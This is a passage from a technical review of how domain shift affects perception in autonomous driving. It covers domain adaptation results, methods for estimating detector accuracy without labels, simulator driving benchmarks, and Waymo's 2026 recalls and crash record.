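With EVA02-L, three of the four adaptation methods lower the average score, and all four lower the night score, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Without adaptation, EVA02-L averages 4.1 points more than MiT-B5 with the best adaptation.

Poor pseudo-labels don't explain the pattern. MiT-B5 was much worse at night before adaptation, so its first pseudo-labels must have been worse too, yet adaptation improved it by 11 to 17 points. For DAFormer, Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues suspect the ImageNet penalty, which was five to ten times larger for EVA02-L and presumably pulled it away from its better pretraining. But AdaptSegNet and ADVENT also lost accuracy, and they have no such penalty.

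The group kept each method's original settings, so tuning might reverse some of the losses, but it would need labels from the target domain, which adaptation is supposed to do without. Chance may explain the smallest losses, because ACDC has only about 100 validation images per condition.

In simulation, too, whether adaptation helped depended on the driving conditions. Sun, Segu and colleagues adapted a network with ADVENT from clear weather to fog, and its score fell from 62.4 to 59.1. Adapting in small steps through thickening fog lowered it further, to 57.3. The same two procedures raised the score in rain from 54.6 to 61.0 and 64.9 respectively, and at night from 42.8 to 45.3 and 47.3.

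They also tested adapting the network during the drive by updating it on each incoming frame. This helped at night with less target data than the other methods needed. However, accuracy in clear daylight fell as the network adapted and did not recover when the simulated day returned. They warn that a network adapted this way is no longer safe to use in its original conditions.

### A few hundred labels

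Labelling some target images works very well with a foundation model. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman first adapted a DINOv2 network from synthetic images to unlabelled Cityscapes images. They then continued training with labels for one sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set, about 186 images, and left the rest unlabelled. The network scored 85 mIoU, the same as one trained on all 2,975 labelled images.

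Those labels accounted for most of the result. The same kind of network, trained on the 186 labelled images and the unlabelled rest without synthetic data, scored 83.5, so the synthetic stage added about 1.5 points. Training on three synthetic datasets and no Cityscapes images gave 79.7. Gómez and colleagues estimate that labelling a street image takes 60 to 90 minutes, so 186 images would take roughly 190 to 280 hours.

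Cityscapes is a favourable case because its images are consistent and taken in daytime, and DINOv2's pretraining favoured similar pictures. It is unclear whether 186 labels would work as well in a city with monsoon rain and unlit roads. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman assume that a company can afford a small labelled set for practically any place where it wants to drive. Rare events are harder to cover, because a few hundred images will contain hardly any of them.

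## Can the loss be estimated before the new place has labels?

An operator preparing to enter a new city can record thousands of images there in a day but cannot score a detector on them until someone labels them. The operator already knows the detector's in-distribution score, so estimating the drop only requires estimating its score in the new city.

Researchers have tried to estimate a detector's accuracy without labels from its own output, from the scores of other models, and from how much the new images differ from the training images. The best recent method for detectors is off by roughly 3 to 6 points of mAP on average and by up to 15 on a single driving dataset. Many of the losses it would have to detect are no larger than these errors.

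### Estimating mAP from the detector's own boxes

A detector such as Faster R-CNN generates many overlapping candidate boxes for each object, then keeps the most confident one and discards the rest. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the discarded boxes to estimate mAP with a method called PCR, which computes two quantities.

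Consistency concerns the final boxes with low confidence. The software draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all the candidates overlapping a final box and compares the two:

consistency = ½ × [IoU + 1 − (distance between centres ÷ half the final box's diagonal)]

A high value is a bad sign because it means that the candidates cluster on a spot where the detector has low confidence, often one with no object in it. Reliability is the share of all candidates, weighted by their confidence, that overlap a high-confidence final box, and it rises with mAP.

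A linear formula turns the two averages into an estimate:

estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × mean consistency + w₂ × mean reliability

To find the weights, Yoo and colleagues took samples of 250 images from labelled datasets and made 50 altered copies of each. They computed both quantities and the true mAP on every copy, fitted the weights by least squares, and estimated the mAP on a dataset they had left out.

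*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced box stability, the main alternative to PCR. The method runs the detector twice on each image, the second time with random parts of its internal feature maps set to zero. It then pairs the boxes from the two runs and puts their average IoU into the same kind of linear formula that PCR uses. Yang and colleagues reported an average error of 2.25 points over ten datasets, with 1.9 on BDD100K, 0.9 on Cityscapes and 4.4 on KITTI.

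Yoo and colleagues tested both methods, along with the detector's average confidence, on RetinaNet, a single-stage detector trained on COCO's cars. They altered one set of calibration images with the edits that Yang and colleagues used, such as changes in sharpness, brightness and rotation, and another with simulated noise, blur, fog, frost and snow at five strengths. The table gives errors in points of mAP. Its last row, calculated from the published scores, shows the error when each dataset's estimate is the detector's mean score on the other nine.

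| Method | Calibration images | BDD100K (true mAP 32.8) | Cityscapes (40.5) | KITTI (42.4) | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | Edited | 0.8 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Box stability | Edited | 0.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Average confidence | Edited | 5.0 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| PCR | Corrupted | 5.7 | 9.5 | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| Box stability | Corrupted | 12.2 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 13.5 |
| Average confidence | Corrupted | 13.5 | 20.9 | 24.0 | 14.2 |
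| Guessing the mean | None | 1.3 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 4.9 |

The choice of calibration images matters as much as the choice of method. Yoo and colleagues argue that simulated fog and noise are more realistic than strong photo edits, yet for this detector, calibrating on fog and noise instead doubles PCR's error and quadruples that of box stability. Box behaviour evidently relates to mAP differently under artificial corruption than in a real new place. An operator can't tell in advance which kind of calibration images will suit the new city.

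Averaged over the four detectors in the study, the guess is off by 5.2 points, which is better than PCR or box stability does with corrupted images. PCR is off by 5.7 points with corrupted images and 3.5 with edited ones, and box stability by 9.0 and 4.9. The guess does well partly because the ten datasets are about equally hard for these detectors, with scores between 25 and 45. It would be far off in a place where accuracy collapsed, which is the case an operator most needs to catch.

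The other methods are also less accurate there. When Yoo and colleagues kept only the hardest tenth of each test set's images, the average error rose to 13.1 points for PCR and 13.9 for box stability. Fitting separate weights to calibration sets with an mAP below 5 cut PCR's error to 5.6, but an operator would have to know the mAP was that low before choosing those weights. Yang and colleagues likewise limit their method to detectors with an mAP above about 15, because a detector that misses most objects leaves few boxes to compare, and objects missed in both runs are not counted.

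With several classes instead of one, PCR hardly beats box stability (7.8 points of error against 8.0).

Without labels, picking the better of two detectors is easier than predicting a detector's score. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, make nine copies of each image with small changes in brightness, blur, noise or colour, and measure how well a detector's boxes agree across them. They trained two detectors on Open Images, a general photo collection, and compared them on 1,000 KITTI images. On 130 of these, both the true scores and the consensus score were clearly higher for one detector, and it was the same detector 95 percent of the time. Average confidence agreed with the true scores in 55 percent of its own set of clear cases, which is close to chance. When one detector had trained for a single pass over the data and the other for 50, the consensus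 score agreed with the true scores in only 73 percent of clear cases.

Agreement has a built-in weakness, visible in the simplified model that Manoharan and colleagues use to justify it. If a detector finds a single object with probability p in each copy, two copies give the same result with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This agreement is 0.82 whether the detector is right 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. The actual score partly avoids this problem by giving zero when neither copy has a box. But a false detection that appears in the same spot in all nine copies still counts as perfect agreement.

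### Confidence that stays high

Average confidence is such a poor estimate of accuracy because networks often remain confident on images where they are wrong. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that confidence-based estimates tend to be too high under domain shift, more so the further the detector's predicted mix of classes is from the true mix. Its detectors use radar, but camera models behave similarly. Yang and colleagues also measured how much a box's confidence changed between their two runs, and this predicted mAP less well than the change in the box's position did. They suspect this is because confidence barely changes even when the box moves a lot.

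Correcting confidence on source data doesn't solve this. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) adjusted networks' confidence to match their accuracy on Cityscapes, but found only marginal gains on IDD and ACDC.

In *LanePerf* (2025), the most thorough test on driving conditions, Wu, Slieter and colleagues trained a lane detector on one condition at a time from the OpenLane dataset and estimated its F1 score, a balance of precision and recall from 0 to 1, in ten others. The true score fell from 0.60 on residential streets to 0.41 on urban ones and 0.37 in parking lots, and from 0.61 in clear weather to 0.47 in rain. Between day and night it fell only from 0.63 to 0.61.

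A lane detector's average confidence, used as an estimate of its accuracy, was off by 0.130 on recordings of about 200 frames. Two versions that use source data to correct for overconfidence were off by 0.176 and 0.183, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the source. Their own estimator, a small network that combines features of the detected lanes with CLIP's features of the whole image, was off by 0.117, though plain average confidence was slightly better at night.

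In seven of the ten conditions, the true change in score was smaller than 0.117. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because errors on single recordings may partly cancel over a city. But the largest loss, in parking lots, also had the largest error, 0.188.

Using CLIP gives the estimator information that doesn't depend on the detector under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies the same idea to image classification by blending a foundation model's predictions with the tested model's and measuring how often the tested model agrees with the blend. The foundation model helps only where its predictions are correct.

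### Extrapolating from other models

Another approach uses the scores of many models to predict the score of one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained large numbers of models on the same data, scored each on held-out data and on shifted data, and plotted one score against the other. The points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

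Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. For 162 models that classified satellite photographs, the line explained 98 percent of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

Driving detectors sometimes behave this way. In the test by Pavlitska and colleagues, a line through the day and night scores of YOLOv7-tiny and YOLOv7x predicts the night scores of the other two day-trained detectors in the table above to within 2 points. *COCO-O* (2023) fitted a line to 11 detectors and found that each additional point of mAP on COCO corresponded to about 0.45 points on a mix of sketches, cartoons, paintings and bad-weather photographs.

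Fitting the line requires labels from the new place, which the operator lacks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way around this for image classifiers, using how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that one can therefore fit the slope and intercept to agreement and apply them to accuracy.

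Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90 percent of images at home and 75 percent in the new city, and another pair agrees on 80 and 62 percent. After the Φ⁻¹ transformation, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.84 and an intercept of −0.40. A model that is 85 percent accurate at home should be about 68 percent accurate in the new city.

Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data don't always follow a line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent on slides from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can break the relation when models fit those labels exactly. This may matter for driving data, since Sakaridis and colleagues reported severe errors in some of BDD100K's labels. Pretraining can also move models to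 a different line, as it did for wildlife photographs in Miller's study. Since foundation models help most on unfamiliar data, a line fitted to older networks would probably underestimate their accuracy there.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither relation holds under all kinds of shift. An operator can at least check agreement without labels, by seeing whether the pairs of models fall on a line. Applying it to detection also requires defining when two detectors agree, since each returns a list of boxes.

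### Measuring how unlike the images are

The remaining approach compares the images themselves. Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on the same images as a segmentation network. It needs no labels, and it rebuilds unfamiliar images less well. For each image they calculated the quality of the reconstruction in decibels:

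PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared pixel error)

They made one histogram of these values for the training images and one for the new images. Their domain mismatch metric is the earth mover's distance between the two histograms, the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Domain mismatch (dB) | Points of mIoU below the score on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
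| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, validation | 1.31 | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K, validation | 8.29 | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K, validation | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes, validation | 0.74 | 9.9 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 3.77 | 9.7 |

Löhdefink and colleagues report rank correlations between mismatch and loss of 0.6 for the Cityscapes models and 0.8 for the BDD100K models. Each correlation covers only five sets of images, two of which come from the source and naturally rank as the easiest. The other three sets form six pairs across the two groups of models, and the metric orders three of those pairs correctly, no better than chance.

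They suggest using the metric as an alarm that goes off when the mismatch exceeds twice its value on the source's validation images. For the models trained on Cityscapes, the alarm rightly goes off on both BDD100K and KITTI. For the models trained on BDD100K, it goes off on KITTI but not on Cityscapes, although the segmentation network loses about 10 points on each.

Other measures of distance do little better at predicting scores. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of a network's features on two sets of images. Yang and colleagues found an error of 7.0 points with it, against 2.3 for box stability, and Wu and colleagues found it less accurate than plain confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Mask Transformer*, use the proxy A-distance, which follows the same idea as Torralba and Efros's dataset-guessing test. They train a classifier to tell source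 from target and convert its error rate ε into a distance:

d = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Zhang and colleagues use the distance to find the image regions that need the most adaptation, not to predict mIoU. For camera rigs, the Rig Contrastive Distance of Bader and colleagues ranks transfers using only calibration data.

Image distance is limited because it ignores the task. The distance between night and day images is the same whether a network has to draw boxes around cars or only determine whether a car is present, but darkness seems to hurt box drawing far more.

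### What the images cannot show

Every method so far assumes that the inputs may change but the correct label for a given input stays the same, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies as a common assumption in this field. New labelling rules break this assumption. If two teams label the same images by different rules, the detector's true score differs between them, but its output and any label-free estimate stay the same, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one team. Yang and colleagues therefore require uniform annotation standards across their datasets, and Wu and colleagues gave up a test between lane datasets because the annotation styles differed.

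Real differences between places can have nearly the same effect. Wang and colleagues' KITTI-trained detector drew boxes around American cars that were roughly the size of German cars. Such boxes would probably have high confidence scores and look stable, even though they fail the IoU threshold.

Labelling a small sample from the new place makes it possible to estimate the loss. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when both the inputs and their labels may change, unlabelled data can show that the inputs have shifted, but only labels from the new place can provide the missing information about each class. The sample has to be separate from any images the operator uses for fine-tuning, and rare classes need more images than common ones.

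Label-free methods can help decide which other recordings to label first. The rank correlation between LanePerf's estimates and the true scores was 0.73, so the recordings with the lowest estimates are a reasonable place to look for failures. Some newer monitors work on single frames. *LFA* (2026) trains a network to flag frames in which a driving detector has missed at least one object, because a frame's mAP can hide a single miss. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) uses unlabelled images to train a segmentation network to detect its own errors, and tests it on scenes ranging from dense city streets to off-road tracks.

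## What does the loss mean for vehicles on the road?

No formula converts a lost point of AP into a number of crashes. AP scores each frame separately, whereas a moving car records the same pedestrian dozens of times, often with several sensors, and then chooses a speed and a path. Each of these steps can compensate for a perception error or make it worse.

### From a missed box to a wrong move

Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses 30 percent of the pedestrians in its frames. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian for half a second would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Under domain shift, however, the cause of a miss often persists, such as dark clothing on an unlit road. In the extreme case, a detector with the same AP could miss the same 30 percent of pedestrians in every frame and always detect the rest, so the chance of missing one for half a second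 would still be 30 percent.

Giving a network more frames doesn't necessarily help. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands, and tested them in a simulator built from real recordings. In conditions absent from training, a transformer that received one frame at a time completed 57.2 percent of its test drives, and one that received the last 16 frames completed 49.2 percent. Mallak and Maalouf call their way of adding frames naive, so a better design might perform better.

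A second sensor helps if it fails in different conditions. Darkness degrades camera images but barely affects LiDAR, while heavy rain affects both. The effect of a detection error also depends on the manoeuvre. A KITTI-trained LiDAR detector may underestimate an American car's width by about half a metre. This would hardly affect a vehicle following that car at 20 metres, but a vehicle passing close beside it could have about 25 centimetres less room than its planner calculated.

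Stored maps can make up for a kerb or stop sign that the model misses, as long as the road hasn't changed. When a road crew closes a lane, the map is wrong until someone updates it, and the car depends on recognizing cones and signs.

### Driving badly with perfect perception

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured how seven learned driving systems cope with unfamiliar situations in the CARLA simulator. They built 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other has the same location and traffic with one change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal in place of a pedestrian or some cones missing from a construction site.

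Their score is the harmonic mean of the success rate (SR) and CARLA's driving score (DS), which penalizes infractions:

score = 2 × DS × SR ÷ (DS + SR)

| System | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
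| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of objects | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |

The average loss is 16.3 percent. PlanT 2.0 loses the most, although it needs no perception because the simulator gives it the true scene. It drove best on the familiar routes but worse than TransFuser++ on the changed ones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0, apparently because it had learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane.

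The changed routes are solvable. A planner with hand-written rules and the same access to the true scene lost only 1.7 percent, but the group had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so this result isn't evidence that rules generalize better than learning.

Detection accuracy did not always determine whether TransFuser++ drove safely. When a parked car stood at an odd angle, the system drew its box at the usual angle but sometimes still drove around the car. On a road blocked by vehicles, it detected the vehicle ahead correctly but planned to drive at full speed, causing a collision. In other cases perception failed, and the system drew no box around an obstacle that was clearly visible in the LiDAR scan.

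For the four systems that drove well on familiar routes, the loss averaged 53.6 percent where the car had to do something new, such as wait at a fully blocked road, and 7.2 percent where it only had to brake for something that looked different. This doesn't mean that perception matters little in general, because the categories of change cover objects, layouts and behaviour, not darkness, weather or new cameras, which cause the largest losses in detection. Gerstenecker and colleagues also limit their conclusions to simulation.

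### One condition at a time

Mallak and Maalouf describe each test setting by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They change one or more factors at a time and measure the loss as the fall in the share of test drives completed, averaged over their networks.

| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rural → urban | 31% |
| Day → night | 31% |
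| Cars → animals | 10% |
| Dry → rain | 7% |
| Rural day → urban night | 29% |
| Spring day → summer night | 81% |

The order agrees with the detection results, in which night was the worst condition and rain was often mild. Going from night to day caused a 67 percent loss, more than twice the loss in the reverse direction, and Pavlitska and colleagues' night-trained detectors also lost a lot of accuracy by day. The losses from separate shifts don't add together, since moving to a city at night was no worse than moving to a city by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest this may be because street lighting restores some of the visible edges.

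Some of the other figures look unreliable. The loss from autumn to spring was 85 percent, larger than the loss from day to night, but the only autumn-trained network the paper describes was trained on a single recorded drive. Each test also lasts at most 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or under seven seconds, so the experiment measures whether a car stays on the road more than how it handles traffic.

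Networks that used features from a foundation model completed 84 to 89 percent of the drives in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 57 percent for the best network without them. The most accurate, built on BLIP-2, takes about 2.4 seconds per decision, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in that time. A version built on DINO completed 84 percent and takes around 40 milliseconds per decision, so most of the gain is available at a usable speed.

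Adding rural night drives to the training data raised the BLIP-2 network's success rate on city streets by day from 60.6 to 70.1 percent, although the added data contained no city driving.

### Limiting where and when the cars drive

Companies that run driverless cars restrict them to an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as certain places and weather, and widen it in steps instead of trying to make perception work everywhere at once. SAE International, a standards body, classifies a car that does all the driving within such a domain as Level 4. No Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere, exists yet.

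The restriction keeps the cars in situations similar to those their developers have trained and tested them on. A company entering a new city can record data there with its own sensors and label it by its own rules, which removes most of the differences found between public datasets and leaves only the new streets and conditions.

Waymo has expanded this way, opening its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and in Los Angeles from 140,000 in 2023 to 5 million in 2024. It did not add freeways to its domain until after 2024. By autumn 2026 it had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities.

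Waymo is still preparing its cars to drive in snow. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps. Waymo first collected tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy places, including Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It then trained its software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface and to adjust speed and braking when the tyres lose grip, and it fitted the sensors with heating and cleaning equipment. The third step is testing on public roads in cities such as Detroit and Denver, on closed courses where Waymo deliberately makes cars lose traction on ice, and in simulated conditions such as snow in New Orleans. Finally, the company sets rules for when its cars may operate in local conditions.

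Waymo gives no accuracy figures for perception in snow and no threshold that a city has to pass, so outsiders can't judge how much of the loss the process removes. Its snow mileage is also small compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles it cites in the same post. A year later, in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) that Waymo had launched in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions.

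An operational design domain is weakest at its boundary. Someone has to predict which conditions are too hard, but without labels from a new place, a detector's average score there is uncertain by several points. The company or the car also has to notice when conditions cross the boundary, and much of what went wrong on the road in 2026 involved this problem.

### Floods

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A robotaxi recall usually means changing the software or operating rules while the cars stay in service.

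According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the manufacturer filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car did detect the water, and the filing describes the defect as slowing down instead of stopping. Perception may still have played a part, because a system that could judge the water's depth might have stopped.

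Waymo first responded by shrinking the operational design domain. On the same day, it used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with an elevated risk of flooding. But in May it paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a car in Atlanta had again driven into a flooded street after an update meant to prevent this.

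On November 18, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain, nearly the average for the whole month. Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road, and it stopped service at about 11 a.m. At least five cars were stuck in flooded streets by then, the mayor said, and some blocked traffic. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one passenger's car that stopped at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's staff moved it remotely to the right-hand lane. The news reports don't establish whether the cars stopped because of what they detected or because the water disabled them.

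Five days later Waymo paused the Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storms. It stopped the cars based on a forecast, so it no longer mattered how well they could recognize deep water. That is a sensible way to deal with a perception or planning problem, but the company loses every ride it would have given.

### Closed freeway lanes

The evidence of perception failures is stronger on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars "did not recognize" signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the May 18 events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. New software, installed on all 3,871 affected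 vehicles by June 29, improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car whenever it might be in a construction zone.

The problem occurred again between October 1 and November 6, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes without correctly recognizing the cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marking the closure, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating conditions on November 6, but three more entered a coned-off construction area on November 9.

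California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides in every state (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On November 20 it was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

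### What the records attribute to perception

Waymo filed a second recall in November over a collision in May. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signaled the car to stop, and the car recognized the signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that had been out of view. The software had failed to retain the signal while the officer was hidden. A metric that scores single frames would still have rated the car's perception as correct when the officer gave the signal.

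School buses are another hazard the cars seem to have recognized. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo changed its software, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026. Most of the violations it is examining happened after the change, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times.

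| Event | What the filings indicate about recognition | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, September 2025 | Car slowed for the bus, then left too early | New software |
| Phoenix freeway ramps, April 2026 | Cars did not recognize the closure signs | Freeway limits, then new software |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Car detected the water and drove on slowly | Limits by weather and map |
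| Officer at a junction, May 2026 | Car recognized the signal but didn't retain it | New software |
| Bay Area freeway lanes, May 2026 | Wrong priorities, failed recognition or both | Freeway limits, then new software |
| Freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Cars did not correctly recognize at least eight closures | Freeway pause, no final remedy by November 20 |

Recognition clearly failed in some of the freeway events. In the flood, the school bus case and the collision at the junction, the main fault came after recognition. None of the filings attributes a failure to domain shift, and the two reports on floods and June's freeway recall leave the form's cause field blank. They also give no detection scores. The training data plausibly contained few closed ramps, but a weak design or a wrong map could produce the same event.

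The events also happened in rare conditions on roads that Waymo knew well. Phoenix is its oldest market, with the most driverless miles, and the San Francisco Bay Area is its second.

Earlier recalls had similarly varied causes. One involved how the cars responded to poles, and another involved a wrong prediction of how a towed vehicle would move, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

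### The crash record

All these incidents come from a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers. The best outside evidence is a July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger) compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

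Waymo's crashes are difficult to compare with those of human drivers because companies must report even minor scrapes, while people don't report about half of all crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the incident descriptions and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported, which left 64 Waymo crashes.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
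|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the chance that anyone is hurt.

Waymo's advantage is smaller in San Francisco mostly because human drivers there crash about half as often as in Phoenix. The Austin figure means little, since one fewer crash would have halved it. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco fell from 2.44 in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024, which is consistent with local experience helping, but the 2023 figure is based on only about six crashes.

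We can't tell from these data whether darkness or rain raises Waymo's crash rate. The fleet had 41 percent of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers, but nobody publishes its mileage by hour, and robotaxis may do more of their driving at night. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other companies or for cities Waymo enters later.

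Waymo's own analysis is larger and more recent, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 on city streets in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, or 841 fewer in total, as Clubic reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. This implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,030. Waymo applies a 32 percent correction to the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. The result depends on that correction, but the IIHS researchers got almost the same percentage for injuries without one.

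A low crash rate is good evidence that the whole system works on the streets where it drives. It reveals little about perception alone, because a careful planner, a restricted domain and remote staff can all make up for weak detection. Both analyses also leave out freeways, where recognition failed most clearly, and crash counts omit cars that enter a closed lane without hitting anything.

### Do the benchmarks overstate or understate the risk?

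For a robotaxi fleet in ordinary conditions, zero-shot losses between public datasets almost certainly overstate the risk, because the fleet keeps its sensors and labelling rules when it moves to a new place. Sun and colleagues' 14 to 17 percent loss for vehicles is a closer guide than BEVDepth's 93 percent. A company can also train on local data before it launches, and it can label far more of that data than the small amounts that recovered much of the loss in published tests.

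The same benchmarks probably understate the risk from rare conditions, mainly because they are too small to contain them. The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 6.4 hours of driving. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 160 miles. Waymo's fleet drove 50 million driverless miles between April and June 2026. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would have come up about 50 times in that driving, but the chance of finding it in a random 160 miles is about 1 in 6,000. Local recording is likely to capture such a hazard only if it goes on for a very long time or someone stages the hazard, as Waymo does with ice.

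Benchmark scores also leave out failures that the labels don't cover. A detector that finds every cone gets a perfect score even if the car then drives between them. Average precision weights every object in a class equally, so a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in the rain counts the same as one standing on a sunny sidewalk. In a large test set, a few missed pedestrians barely change the score.

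The benchmarks may be more relevant to cars that people buy than to robotaxis. IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that partly automated systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, are widely available and require a driver who is ready to take over at any time. Owners can drive these cars where the manufacturer has recorded little or no data, so the cars' perception models may face conditions closer to a zero-shot test than a robotaxi's do. The driver is supposed to catch the errors, but IIHS adds that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.
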